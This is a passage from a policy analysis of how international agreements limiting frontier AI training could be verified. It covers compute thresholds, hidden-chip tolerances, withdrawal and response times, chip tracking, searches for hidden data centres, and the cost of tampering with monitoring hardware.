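| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | None listed | 1,600 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 160,000 |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 160,000 |

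The tolerances in the last column differ by a factor of a thousand. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding 160,000 H100s in one place, whereas 160 would fit in an ordinary small building. A ban with a higher threshold is therefore much easier to enforce, but it is only useful if dangerous models take more compute to train than it allows. Even a perfectly enforced ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would not prevent a dangerous model from being trained with 10<sup>26</sup>.

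Besides the limits on training runs, Scher and colleagues would put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. This threshold fits the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because even the largest unmonitored cluster would have to run for far longer than 180 days to break the ban. Sixteen H100s would need about five years at the working speed used here, or two years at the faster speed that Scher and colleagues assume. They also chose the number because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual owns more.

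The same test applies to the computing speed limits that Koopmanschap and Barten list. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that speed would need nearly eight years to reach their 10<sup>27</sup> limit. Aguirre's speed limit is ten times higher, so a cluster just within it could reach 10<sup>27</sup> in about 290 days. That still exceeds 180 days but leaves much less margin for a slow response.

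The limit of 16 applies to each cluster, but the tolerance of 160 applies to all the hidden chips that can work on one run. Ten legal, unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s would add up to 160. Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a site, have fast connections, or work together over any network. It also bans research on training across scattered sites. The legal definition seems adequate, but an inspector would still have to notice that ten small clusters in ten cities were cooperating. Split training can now work with far less communication, so the traffic between the clusters might not reveal this.

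### Head starts

The formula assumes that the forbidden run starts from nothing. A state that already has a model can start from that, much as Iran could have started from low-enriched uranium. If the state has legally completed C<sub>0</sub> FLOP of the training, the limit becomes

hidden chips ≤ (C − C<sub>0</sub>) / (FLOP per chip-day × (D + R))

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a laboratory openly trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Someone copies the model to a hidden site and continues training it there. The hidden site needs only another 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to reach the limit, so the 180-day tolerance falls from 16,000 H100s to 1,600. The theft might be hard to notice, because copying the model's file leaves the original in place.

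Scher and colleagues address this with a separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP on further training of models that existed before the agreement. By their count, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty can't recall them and can only restrict what people do with them.

The 16-chip rule protects this lower limit less well. At the working speed used here, 16 H100s perform almost exactly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 180 days, and at the faster speed they take 73 days. A small team with one legal, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the limit on further training in a few months. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double these times. Whether this matters depends on how much 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of further training can improve an old model, and that will change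 as training methods improve.

### When is a violation decisive?

A state that secretly crosses a legal limit has broken the agreement, but it may not have gained much. If its new model is only a few weeks ahead of everyone else's, the others can end the agreement and catch up. A violation is decisive if it creates a lead the others can't close in time. C in the formula should be the compute needed for a decisive violation, which might be far from the amount at which the treaty's ban begins.

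The tolerance could be higher, because developers rarely get a new model right in a single attempt. If a state needed five runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, counting experiments and failures, the 180-day tolerance would be about 80,000 H100s instead of 16,000. The tolerance could also be much lower if a modest amount of extra training turned an existing model into one that could automate AI research. A cautious verifier would plan for the lower tolerance, though inspections could not enforce one that was too small.

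Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, instead measures a lead in months. He models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development when one is six months ahead. If the follower cheats while the leader complies, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's progress (81% at the start, in Gan's example) comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. The leader has at most 12 months to detect the cheating and respond.

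The time available to respond to cheating shrinks during the pause, because research stops but both countries keep adding compute. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months. After two years of pause, the follower could reach the leader's level in 5.7 months, although neither country has a better model than before. The less time there is to respond, the more both sides must spend on monitoring to deter cheating. After about 19 months of pause, the time to respond falls below about 6.9 months, and monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them.

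| Change to the example | Pause remains worthwhile until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both sides do matched safety research that each can verify | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |

A rival that is closer behind leaves even less time. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are equally capable, the agreement holds only if a country that cheats would need a lead of at least 6.9 months to gain a decisive advantage, so the agreement fails if a three-month lead is enough.

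The exact months mean little, since Gan says his numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates, and he assumes each country's gains and losses. The mechanism is more convincing, because it requires only that compute keeps growing while the frontier stands still. Scher and colleagues would allow the two leading powers to cap yearly production of AI chips, partly to prevent a rapid breakout. Such a cap should slow the process Gan describes by slowing the growth of compute.

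### Leaving openly

A state that withdraws openly can use every chip it owns. With a million H100-equivalents in declared data centres, like the company in the earlier example, it could reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single run in about three days and 10<sup>27</sup> in about 29. Inspectors in those data centres might notice within an hour, but there would still be hardly any time to respond.

Treaties usually require notice of withdrawal. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends four months for an AI agreement. He imagines a country outside the agreement obtaining enough chips for a run at the legal limit and starting to build a data centre for them. The members would want to be free of the limit before the outsider could use the data centre. The fastest construction of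 a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer.

Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice because they worry about what a departing country might do. During that year, the country would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable, with inspectors watching. A long notice period protects the remaining members at the expense of a member that has good reason to leave. Finke's notice period seems too short if the main danger is another member with a million chips. It makes more sense if the agreement leaves out a country that could become a serious competitor.

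A notice period only helps if the departing state respects it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before the period ended. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and argued that it needed to wait only one more day. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed didn't stop its programme.

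A cap on declared chips could lengthen the breakout time, as the cap on centrifuges did in Iran. But keeping a state a year away from a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would require capping the entire country at about 7,900 H100s. For 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the cap would be 79,000, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's main AI laboratory alone. Few governments would agree to give up that much ordinary commercial AI. Scher and colleagues discuss the extreme version, in which the world dismantles its AI chips and the factories that make them. A cheat might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decide against this because they think monitoring can work and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI systems.

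The remaining factors are where the chips are and whether they can be disabled. Chips kept at a few known sites are easier for other countries to watch and, in the worst case, attack. Scher and colleagues also mention putting important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement. They also describe a pair of "killswitches" that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters.

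A gentler method, described by Al Ramiah and colleagues, is to license chips to perform only a set amount of computation before they need new authorisation, even without an internet connection. If a state withdrew, the others would stop renewing its licences. But each allowance would have to be small. A million H100s with a week's allowance left could perform about 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, enough for two runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but only a quarter of a run of 10<sup>27</sup>. Preventing even one run of 10<sup>26</sup> would require an allowance of less than three days.

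Killswitches and licences give a foreign government power over computers that a country's hospitals and banks may depend on. A state might fear that a rival would use this power in an unrelated dispute, or just before a war. The methods also assume that the chips' owner can't remove the lock, but Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker might defeat a version that relies on the chip's built-in software. Finke assumes, pessimistically, that states will have no such power over each other's chips. In that case, he thinks a great power's main reason to comply is the damage that a violation would do to its reputation.

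### Would a response come in time?

Proposals for AI agreements cover how to detect violations in more depth than how to respond to them. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their own analysis stops at detection. Yet response time (R) counts as much as detection time (D) in the formula, and it may be harder to shorten, since hiring more inspectors can speed up detection but won't make two governments agree on a response.

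The draft by Scher and colleagues has some of the tightest deadlines. A state accused of a violation must reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If its rivals still want an inspection, it must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. On paper, inspectors could be inside a suspicious building in about a week.

But an inspection needs the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. Read literally, this rule lets either country block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the members of the inspection team. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions one way to reduce the damage, which is to treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can. Other states would then know sooner that something was wrong, but they would have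 to act on suspicion instead of proof.

If an inspection confirms a forbidden run, someone still has to stop it. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, which may take months or years to work. As a last resort, they would allow members to sabotage or bomb the data centre, and they want the treaty to say that other members won't treat this as an act of aggression. As a precedent, they cite the attacks by Israeli and then American aircraft on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The precedent is weak for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, because both have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate and Iran had none. Either country seems unlikely to accept the bombing of its data centres because of a clause it had signed.

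A more credible response, which Gan and Aarne and Petrie all assume, is that the betrayed country restarts its own development. This doesn't stop the forbidden run, so the requirement behind the formula no longer applies. The outcome depends instead on how quickly the betrayed country can restart, and whether it can catch up before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. A country that keeps its chips installed and its researchers employed during a pause could restart in weeks. But the same preparations would make it easier for that country to break out, which would give its rival reason to worry.

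The United States and China haven't agreed to any limit on chips or training runs. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for the agreement they propose did not yet exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between the two governments and better information about where the world's AI chips are.

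Some researchers are planning for a time when the will does exist. In Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. That pause lasts 60 months, but in Gan's example a pause stops being worthwhile after 32 months even if monitoring costs half as much.

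## How much of the world's AI compute must be accounted for?

An agreement that bans training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP could tolerate about 16,000 hidden H100s if its members have 180 days to find and stop a violation. That allowance has to absorb everything the inspectors miss. Some of it will be chips they have never heard of, and some will be chips they visit every month whose owner lies about the work. An illustrative budget adds the two together:

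undetected compute = S × [(1 − c) + c × q]

S is the relevant stock of compute, c is the share of it that the inspectors cover, and q is the share of covered compute whose misuse they fail to detect.

Suppose S is 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about what chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. With a tolerance of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would suit a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if the members had about 290 days, the two gaps together can total at most 0.5% of the stock. With a tolerance of 16,000, they can total at most 0.08%. The table shows the undetected compute, in H100-equivalents, for several combinations.

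| Coverage (c) | No misuse of covered chips (q = 0) | q = 0.1% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4,040,000 | 4,056,000 | 4,202,000 |
| 95% | 1,010,000 | 1,029,000 | 1,202,000 |
| 99% | 202,000 | 222,000 | 402,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,200 | 40,400 | 222,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 20,200 | 202,000 |

At the 80% coverage that Harack and colleagues imagined, ending all misuse would only reduce the undetected total from 4.2 million to 4 million. At 99.9% coverage, it would reduce the total from 222,000 to about 20,000. Even with perfect coverage, misuse of one chip in a thousand would exceed a limit of 16,000. Keeping misuse below that rate depends largely on how hard the chips are to tamper with.

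To check whether one state is cheating, inspectors need S to be the stock that state controls, rather than the world's stock. ChinaTalk's median estimates for chips inside China add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and 16,000 is 0.9% of that. Five American companies own about 14.3 million, of which 16,000 is 0.11%. If both governments insisted on the same absolute limit, inspectors of the American chips would have to meet a standard about eight times as strict in percentage terms. The Chinese figure is much less certain, though, and a quarter of it consists of smuggled chips, whose holders have strong reasons not to declare them.

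### Chips or H100-equivalents?

The 20.2 million is almost certainly a count of H100-equivalents, although Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Epoch AI's data on chip owners, describe it as a number of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. The breakdown by owner is also consistent with this unit. The five largest owners hold 71% of the total, or 14.3 million. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had about 850,000, and xAI had 550,000. Together these seven companies held 15.7 million, the same number that Koopmanschap and Barten say researchers can trace to an owner.

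The difference between H100-equivalents and physical chips matters to an inspector who counts hardware. CoreWeave's 850,000 H100-equivalents were only about 520,000 chips, because many were Nvidia's newer Blackwells, which count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents each. A cheat could therefore reach 16,000 H100-equivalents with 6,400 Blackwells, which would fill about ninety 72-chip racks. A single rack is equivalent to 180 H100s, which exceeds the tolerance of 160 for a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

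The measure also works better for rules on training models than for rules on running them. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia's H20 has little arithmetic power but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it is arguably better than an H100 at serving users, even though it counts as only 0.15 of an H100. A treaty that limited how widely states deployed AI would need a different unit.

Many of the chips in the total were not yet running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if chips take one quarter to install after sale, and about 12 million if they take two. The other 4 to 8 million would have been with server assemblers, in warehouses or in half-finished data centres. Inspectors who visited only working data centres would miss hundreds of times more than 16,000. The total leaves out Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion.

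By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had risen 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total stock would reach about 53 million by the end of 2026, and a limit of 16,000 would allow only 0.03% of it to go unaccounted for.

### Who owns the chips, and where are they?

Epoch AI estimates that seven owners hold 78% of the world's AI compute, based on sales figures rather than a count of chips. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch AI divides that share among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks whether the result is plausible given what each company spent on equipment. The method is reasonable for studying the industry, but it can't show that any particular chip is where its owner says it is.

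Koopmanschap and Barten divide the remaining 4.5 million into 1.12 million held by Chinese owners and 3.36 million held by others. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the second group includes smaller AI clouds, government-backed projects outside the United States, businesses that buy their own hardware, and scientific laboratories. Tesla alone has disclosed 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that million, about sixty times the 16,000 that an agreement might tolerate, as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

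Smuggling makes the ownership data even less reliable. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia correctly identifies its sales to the biggest customers, and that most smuggled chips pass through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. If both assumptions are right, the smuggled chips are mostly among the 3.36 million, listed under buyers who no longer have them.

Fewer chips have a known location than a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had matched 15% of the total to identified facilities, using permits, company documents and satellite images. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had expanded to cover an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute at 86 sites. Each site held about 0.5% of the total on average, which is the entire budget under a tolerance of 100,000, so inspectors who overlooked one average site would have no room for any other mistake.

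These researchers work from public sources and concentrate on large sites, so a government with legal powers could do much better. But the covered share would still have to rise from 44% to more than 99.9%, and the last few percent will be the hardest to find because they include any compute that people are trying to hide.

### Can inspectors search for hidden data centres?

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, contains the most detailed public comparison of detection limits by facility size. The three tasks it describes correspond to parts of the budget. Preventing violations at monitored sites keeps q low, while tracking new chips and finding existing ones keep c high.

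They expect that governments could handle two of these tasks with today's technology, partly because each has a drastic last resort. If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. If they can't track new chips, governments can stop production, since only a handful of factories make them. Governments have no such last resort for a data centre that nobody has found. Yet proposals for AI agreements focus more on preventing violations at monitored sites than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, and two of them, one by Al Ramiah and colleagues and one by Aguirre, include no measure for detecting hidden facilities.

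Smaller data centres are harder to find, mainly because their cooling equipment looks less unusual. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, so it requires cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which buildings of that size rarely have. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

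The table summarises their findings. The last column is an illustration that applies the working speed used earlier to a run of 180 days.

| Facility (H100-equivalents) | Power | If nobody hides it | If someone hides it | Largest run in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Hard to hide, but possible | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | May escape | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
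| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to distinguish from other buildings | Likely to escape | 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | Likely to escape | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

Electricity records have much the same limits. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts. Inspectors would also need the local utility's help, and a state could avoid the utility by generating its own power. Still, a building that looks ordinary from above may draw a suspicious amount of electricity, so the two methods work better together.

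Other methods help less with the initial search. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Intercepting internet traffic reveals little, since the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data centre. Seismic and acoustic sensors could pick up the vibration of cooling machinery, even underground, but someone has to place them near the building, so they are useful only for confirming suspicions about a particular site.

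The 10-megawatt limit rests on thin evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten took it from a single open project by Joshua Clymer, who built a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program identified every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that such a study can show detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but can't establish the smallest facility a determined search would find. Intelligence agencies may have undisclosed methods, but inspectors would also need a low rate of false alarms. If a program mistook one ordinary building in a thousand for a data centre, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads.

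The limit also applies more to power use than to the number of chips. By Epoch AI's power figures for CoreWeave's data centres, 10 megawatts of computing equipment could mean about 6,800 H100s, or 4,800 Blackwells with the capacity of about 12,000 H100s. As chips become more efficient, a building just small enough to escape notice will contain more compute.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider active concealment the least certain part of their analysis. They also leave out gaming graphics cards and general-purpose processors, and do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles could stop a search before it reaches any technical limit.

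Compared with the tolerances calculated earlier for 180 days, these results are encouraging only for the most permissive bans. A ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP can tolerate 160,000 hidden H100s, too many to conceal easily in one building. A ban at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can tolerate 16,000, which is within the range that Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out under concealment. Bans at lower thresholds can tolerate only 1,600 or 160, too few for a search from above to detect even without concealment.

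All of this assumes that the hidden chips are in one place. A state could instead put 1,000 H100s in each of sixteen buildings and use them together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects a covert training run to be highly distributed, and suggests that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. Using more buildings creates more chances of discovery. If each building has an independent 10% chance of being found, inspectors have an 81% chance of finding at least one. But finding one would uncover only a sixteenth of the chips. The discovery would be most useful if it led inspectors to the other buildings, through shared suppliers or a frightened employee.

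### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors could avoid most of this search by following each chip from the factory. A chip has an identity wherever it goes, so one bound for a shipping container is as easy to list as one bound for a 100-megawatt campus. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think tracking remains workable as the forbidden amount of compute falls, although a violator who needs fewer chips can more easily steal enough of them in transit.

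Tracking is feasible because advanced chips pass through few factories. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory, where no other company can match its scale and yield. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips need. A verifier could therefore compare counts from different stages of production. For example, if the memory makers ship enough parts for a million chips but the packaging plant reports 950,000, someone would have to explain the difference.

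Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow every new AI chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers of chips or chip-making equipment to anyone outside the agreement, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. A secret factory could undermine this system, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build one for frontier chips today. If that changes, the factory should still be easier to find than the data centres its chips would supply.

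*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends focusing on chips rather than buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and covert sites are hard to find. Distributed training also lets many data centres act as one, which makes the individual building a poor unit to regulate. Inspectors would use declarations and visits to establish where the chips are at a starting date, then make sure they stay under observation.

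The report describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to ensure that none leave. Governments could start inspections immediately if they were willing to let foreign inspectors in. Alternatively, a chip could prove its rough location by replying to servers around the world, because the delay in its reply limits how far it can be from each server. This would be less intrusive than a visit, but each chip would need to protect a secret key that identifies it. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

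*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats missing chips as a separate verification goal. States would have to show that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. A device attached to a known chip can't show this. For undeclared compute, the paper proposes relying heavily on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. It lists satellite images among several less robust supplements. The paper covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, so it doesn't claim to enforce a tolerance as low as 160.

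Even a good count has errors, and the budget allows only very small ones. The *Changelog* (2026) from Epoch AI records that in April Epoch removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, from its total because it hadn't properly subtracted Oracle's chips from those of unlisted owners. Epoch's 90% interval for Google's own TPU chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave is a public company that discloses its power capacity and at times its chip count, but the interval for its chips is still 55,000 wide, more than three times a tolerance of 16,000.

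Inspectors with serial numbers could track chips far better than outside researchers, who have to infer chip numbers from revenue. But some chips fail testing, break in use or go back for repair, and inspectors would need a trustworthy record of what happened to each one. Suppose chips equivalent to 13 million H100s leave the factories in a year and someone falsely lists 0.1% of them as scrap. That would divert 13,000 H100-equivalents, which is most of the tolerance, and a second year at the same rate would exceed it.

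Chinese factories would pose a larger problem. Records from TSMC and the foreign memory makers reveal little about chips that China makes itself, and ChinaTalk's range for that production is more than thirty times as wide as a tolerance of 16,000. Inspectors would therefore need access to factories in China, and China would presumably want access to TSMC's in return. Even with that access, inspectors could not observe production that took place before they arrived.

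### Chips made before the rule

Counting from the factory works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Millions of chips are already in use with no mechanism to report where they are or what they do. These legacy chips become a smaller share of the total as new chips arrive, but their number falls only when they break or their owners discard them.

Suppose that every new chip carried a governance mechanism from the end of 2025, that the world's stock of chips doubled each year, and that no chips were retired.

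| Years after the mandate | Total stock (million H100-equivalents) | Chips without the mechanism (million) | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 100% |
| 1 | 40.4 | 20.2 | 50% |
| 2 | 80.8 | 20.2 | 25% |
| 3 | 161.6 | 20.2 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 323.2 | 20.2 | 6.25% |

After four years of new production, the uncovered share would fall to about 6%, or about 2% at the faster growth rate Epoch AI recently measured. But the legacy chips could still do as much computing as when the mandate began.

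How much this helps depends on the rule, as it does with the aging of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that 1.8 million H100-equivalents were already in China, which would be only 0.6% of the world's stock in the fourth year. If new chips were hard to divert, an American official enforcing an export control could reasonably stop worrying about the old ones. But under an agreement that bans runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the same chips could in theory complete a forbidden run in less than two days if they all worked together.

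Retirement would shrink the stock of legacy chips, but slowly. If a fifth of the remaining chips wore out each year, 8.3 million H100-equivalents would be left after four years, and it would take 32 years to get down to 16,000. If half retired each year, it would take about ten years. A state that planned to cheat could also keep its old chips running longer than a business would, or store some unused.

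Inspectors could still account for legacy chips without relying on a mechanism inside them. Owners could move the chips to monitored buildings, where inspectors measure power and network traffic from outside, or switch them off under observation. Koopmanschap and Barten think these checks might work for any type of chip, but consider it an open question whether they cover every case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly says that states could probably add network monitors and power sensors to existing hardware, whereas a system based on security features inside the chip might require them to replace insecure chips.

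These measures would still apply only to the chips that owners declare. If an agreement took effect when there were 20.2 million legacy H100-equivalents and owners declared 99% of them, 202,000 would remain unmonitored. That is about thirteen times the tolerance for a ban at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The first declaration may therefore matter more than any later improvement in technology. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if states track all new chips reliably, inspectors have to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins.

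### How long would a rollout take?

Each year before the mandate adds to the legacy stock. If the stock doubles annually and the mechanism arrives two years late, there will be 80.8 million legacy H100-equivalents instead of 20.2 million.

Published estimates of development time are scarce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could probably design and test one version of a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. This version would put a secure processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. But the report finds that the vast majority of the verification approaches it covers still need years of research and development, and argues that physical access for inspectors can often substitute for them in the meantime.

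The two-year estimate covers designing and testing the device, but not fitting it to millions of chips. CoreWeave said it had installed more than 50,000 Blackwells within weeks of getting access to a finished data centre. As a rough illustration, suppose a retrofit crew could also handle 50,000 chips a month. If the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents had the same mix of chips as CoreWeave's, they would be about 12 million physical chips. One crew would need about twenty years to retrofit them all, and twenty crews would need about a year. The real pace might be very different, since nobody has retrofitted AI chips on this scale.

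A mechanism built only into new chips would avoid the retrofit but take longer to cover the stock. If development took two years and the stock then doubled each year, the uncovered share would fall to 6% after six years in total. Chip designs also take time to reach production, so a mechanism finished just after a new design was settled might have to wait for the next one.

Personnel-based methods need the least preparation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that whistleblower programmes don't depend on new or complex technology. A state that wanted an agreement next year would have to rely mostly on declarations, visits and informants.

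### What each objective needs

An export control can still work with a fairly large error. In the earlier example, the United States and its partners added 10 million H100-equivalents in a year and could accept 300,000 smuggled ones, or 3%. Smuggling in 2025 was already close to that share. Epoch AI's median estimate was 480,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3.6% of the compute added that year, when the world's stock tripled to about 20 million. Better enforcement could plausibly lower that share to 3%.

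For a domestic rule, who owns the missing chips matters more than how many are missing. A developer with fewer than about 8,000 H100s needs more than a year to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If every overlooked owner had fewer chips than that, and none of them combined their chips, the regulator could safely ignore them all. In principle, a list covering 78% of the compute could be good enough, while one covering 99% would fail if the missing 1% belonged to one company. Facilities with 8,000 H100s are also near the size at which a search starts to work. The regulator's main concern would then be q, because the largest companies can fit a forbidden run into a tiny share of their covered chips.

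An agreement between states has no such margin, because the other members must assume that one government controls all the missing chips and can use them together. The table gives illustrative needs for each objective. The shares for an agreement are based on the world's stock at the end of 2025 and would be larger for a single state.

| Objective | What the verifier has to track | Illustrative tolerance (H100-equivalents) | Share that may escape | Prospects with current methods |
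|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export control | New chips, from sale to final destination | 300,000 a year out of 10 million added | 3% | Within reach; the leak in 2025 was about 3.6% on Epoch AI's median |
| Domestic rule at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Every owner or cloud customer able to complete such a run | About 8,000 in the hands of any one developer, for a run of up to a year | No fixed share | Good for rented chips if providers pool their records; weak for use inside the largest companies |
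| Agreement with a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | All AI chips, including those in transit | 160,000 | 0.8% | A search would probably find a single site; scattered chips could escape |
| Agreement with a ban at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | The same | 16,000 | 0.08% | A search could miss a concealed site; requires nearly complete declarations and factory counts |
| Agreement with a ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The same, down to single racks | 160 | 0.0008% | Out of reach for any search from above and for any published count |

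## How hard must the chips be to tamper with?

An agreement that can tolerate 16,000 hidden H100s can also tolerate 16,000 H100s that inspectors visit every month, even if the owner has defeated the monitoring on them, as long as the owner has no other unmonitored chips. A state using only chips the inspectors know about would have to tamper with more than 16,000 of them to undermine the agreement. The chips are hard enough to tamper with if doing this would cost too much, take too long, or attract attention.

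### What an attack costs

The cost of subverting a number of chips can be written as

cost = F + a × N

where F is the one-off cost of finding a weakness and learning to use it, a is the further cost per chip, and N is the number of chips. Someone may have to repeat a physical attack by hand on every chip, which makes a large. A flaw in the design, by contrast, is present in every chip of that design, and using it on one more chip may cost almost nothing.

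The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers. For the repeated attack, F is $1 million and a is $10,000. For the shared flaw, F is $50 million and a is $10.

| Chips subverted | Attack repeated on each chip | Flaw shared by the whole design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | $50 million |
| 160 | $2.6 million | $50 million |
| 16,000 | $161 million | $50 million |
| 1,000,000 | $10 billion | $60 million |

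Looking for a shared flaw becomes the cheaper option at about 4,900 chips. A country that needed 16,000 chips would save about $111 million this way, and could then open the other 984,000 for less than $10 million. For that design, the undetected share of covered compute (q in the earlier budget) could jump from almost zero to 100%. Using several designs would limit the damage, but not enough. If a country had the equivalent of a million H100s split equally among four designs, a flaw in one design would open the equivalent of 250,000 H100s, which is more than even a ban at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP could tolerate over 180 days.

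Repeating an attack also takes time and ruins chips. Suppose each attempt takes a technician one day and half the attempts ruin the chip. Subverting 16,000 chips would then take twenty technicians more than four years, or a thousand technicians about a month. It would also leave 16,000 ruined chips, worth $400 million at $25,000 each, which the owner would have to explain at the next count.

Past experience suggests that verifiers should expect shared flaws. Ansari gives the example of SGX, Intel's system for protecting data inside a processor even from the computer's owner. Researchers have repeatedly found serious weaknesses in it. A manufacturer can often fix a software flaw with an update, if the owner installs it, but may have to replace the hardware if the flaw is in cryptography wired into the chip.

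Raising F requires careful design, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial chips are designed carefully enough. Chip companies hurry to release new products, and their customers are poorly equipped to judge security. Aarne and Petrie prefer an open-source design that experts from rival states can examine. States might still suspect a hidden weakness, because people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. Each bloc could therefore supply its own security processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. An attacker would then need a flaw in both processors, though a mistake in their shared specification could still compromise both.

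### Tamper evidence and tamper-proofing

Ansari distinguishes three tiers of adversary:

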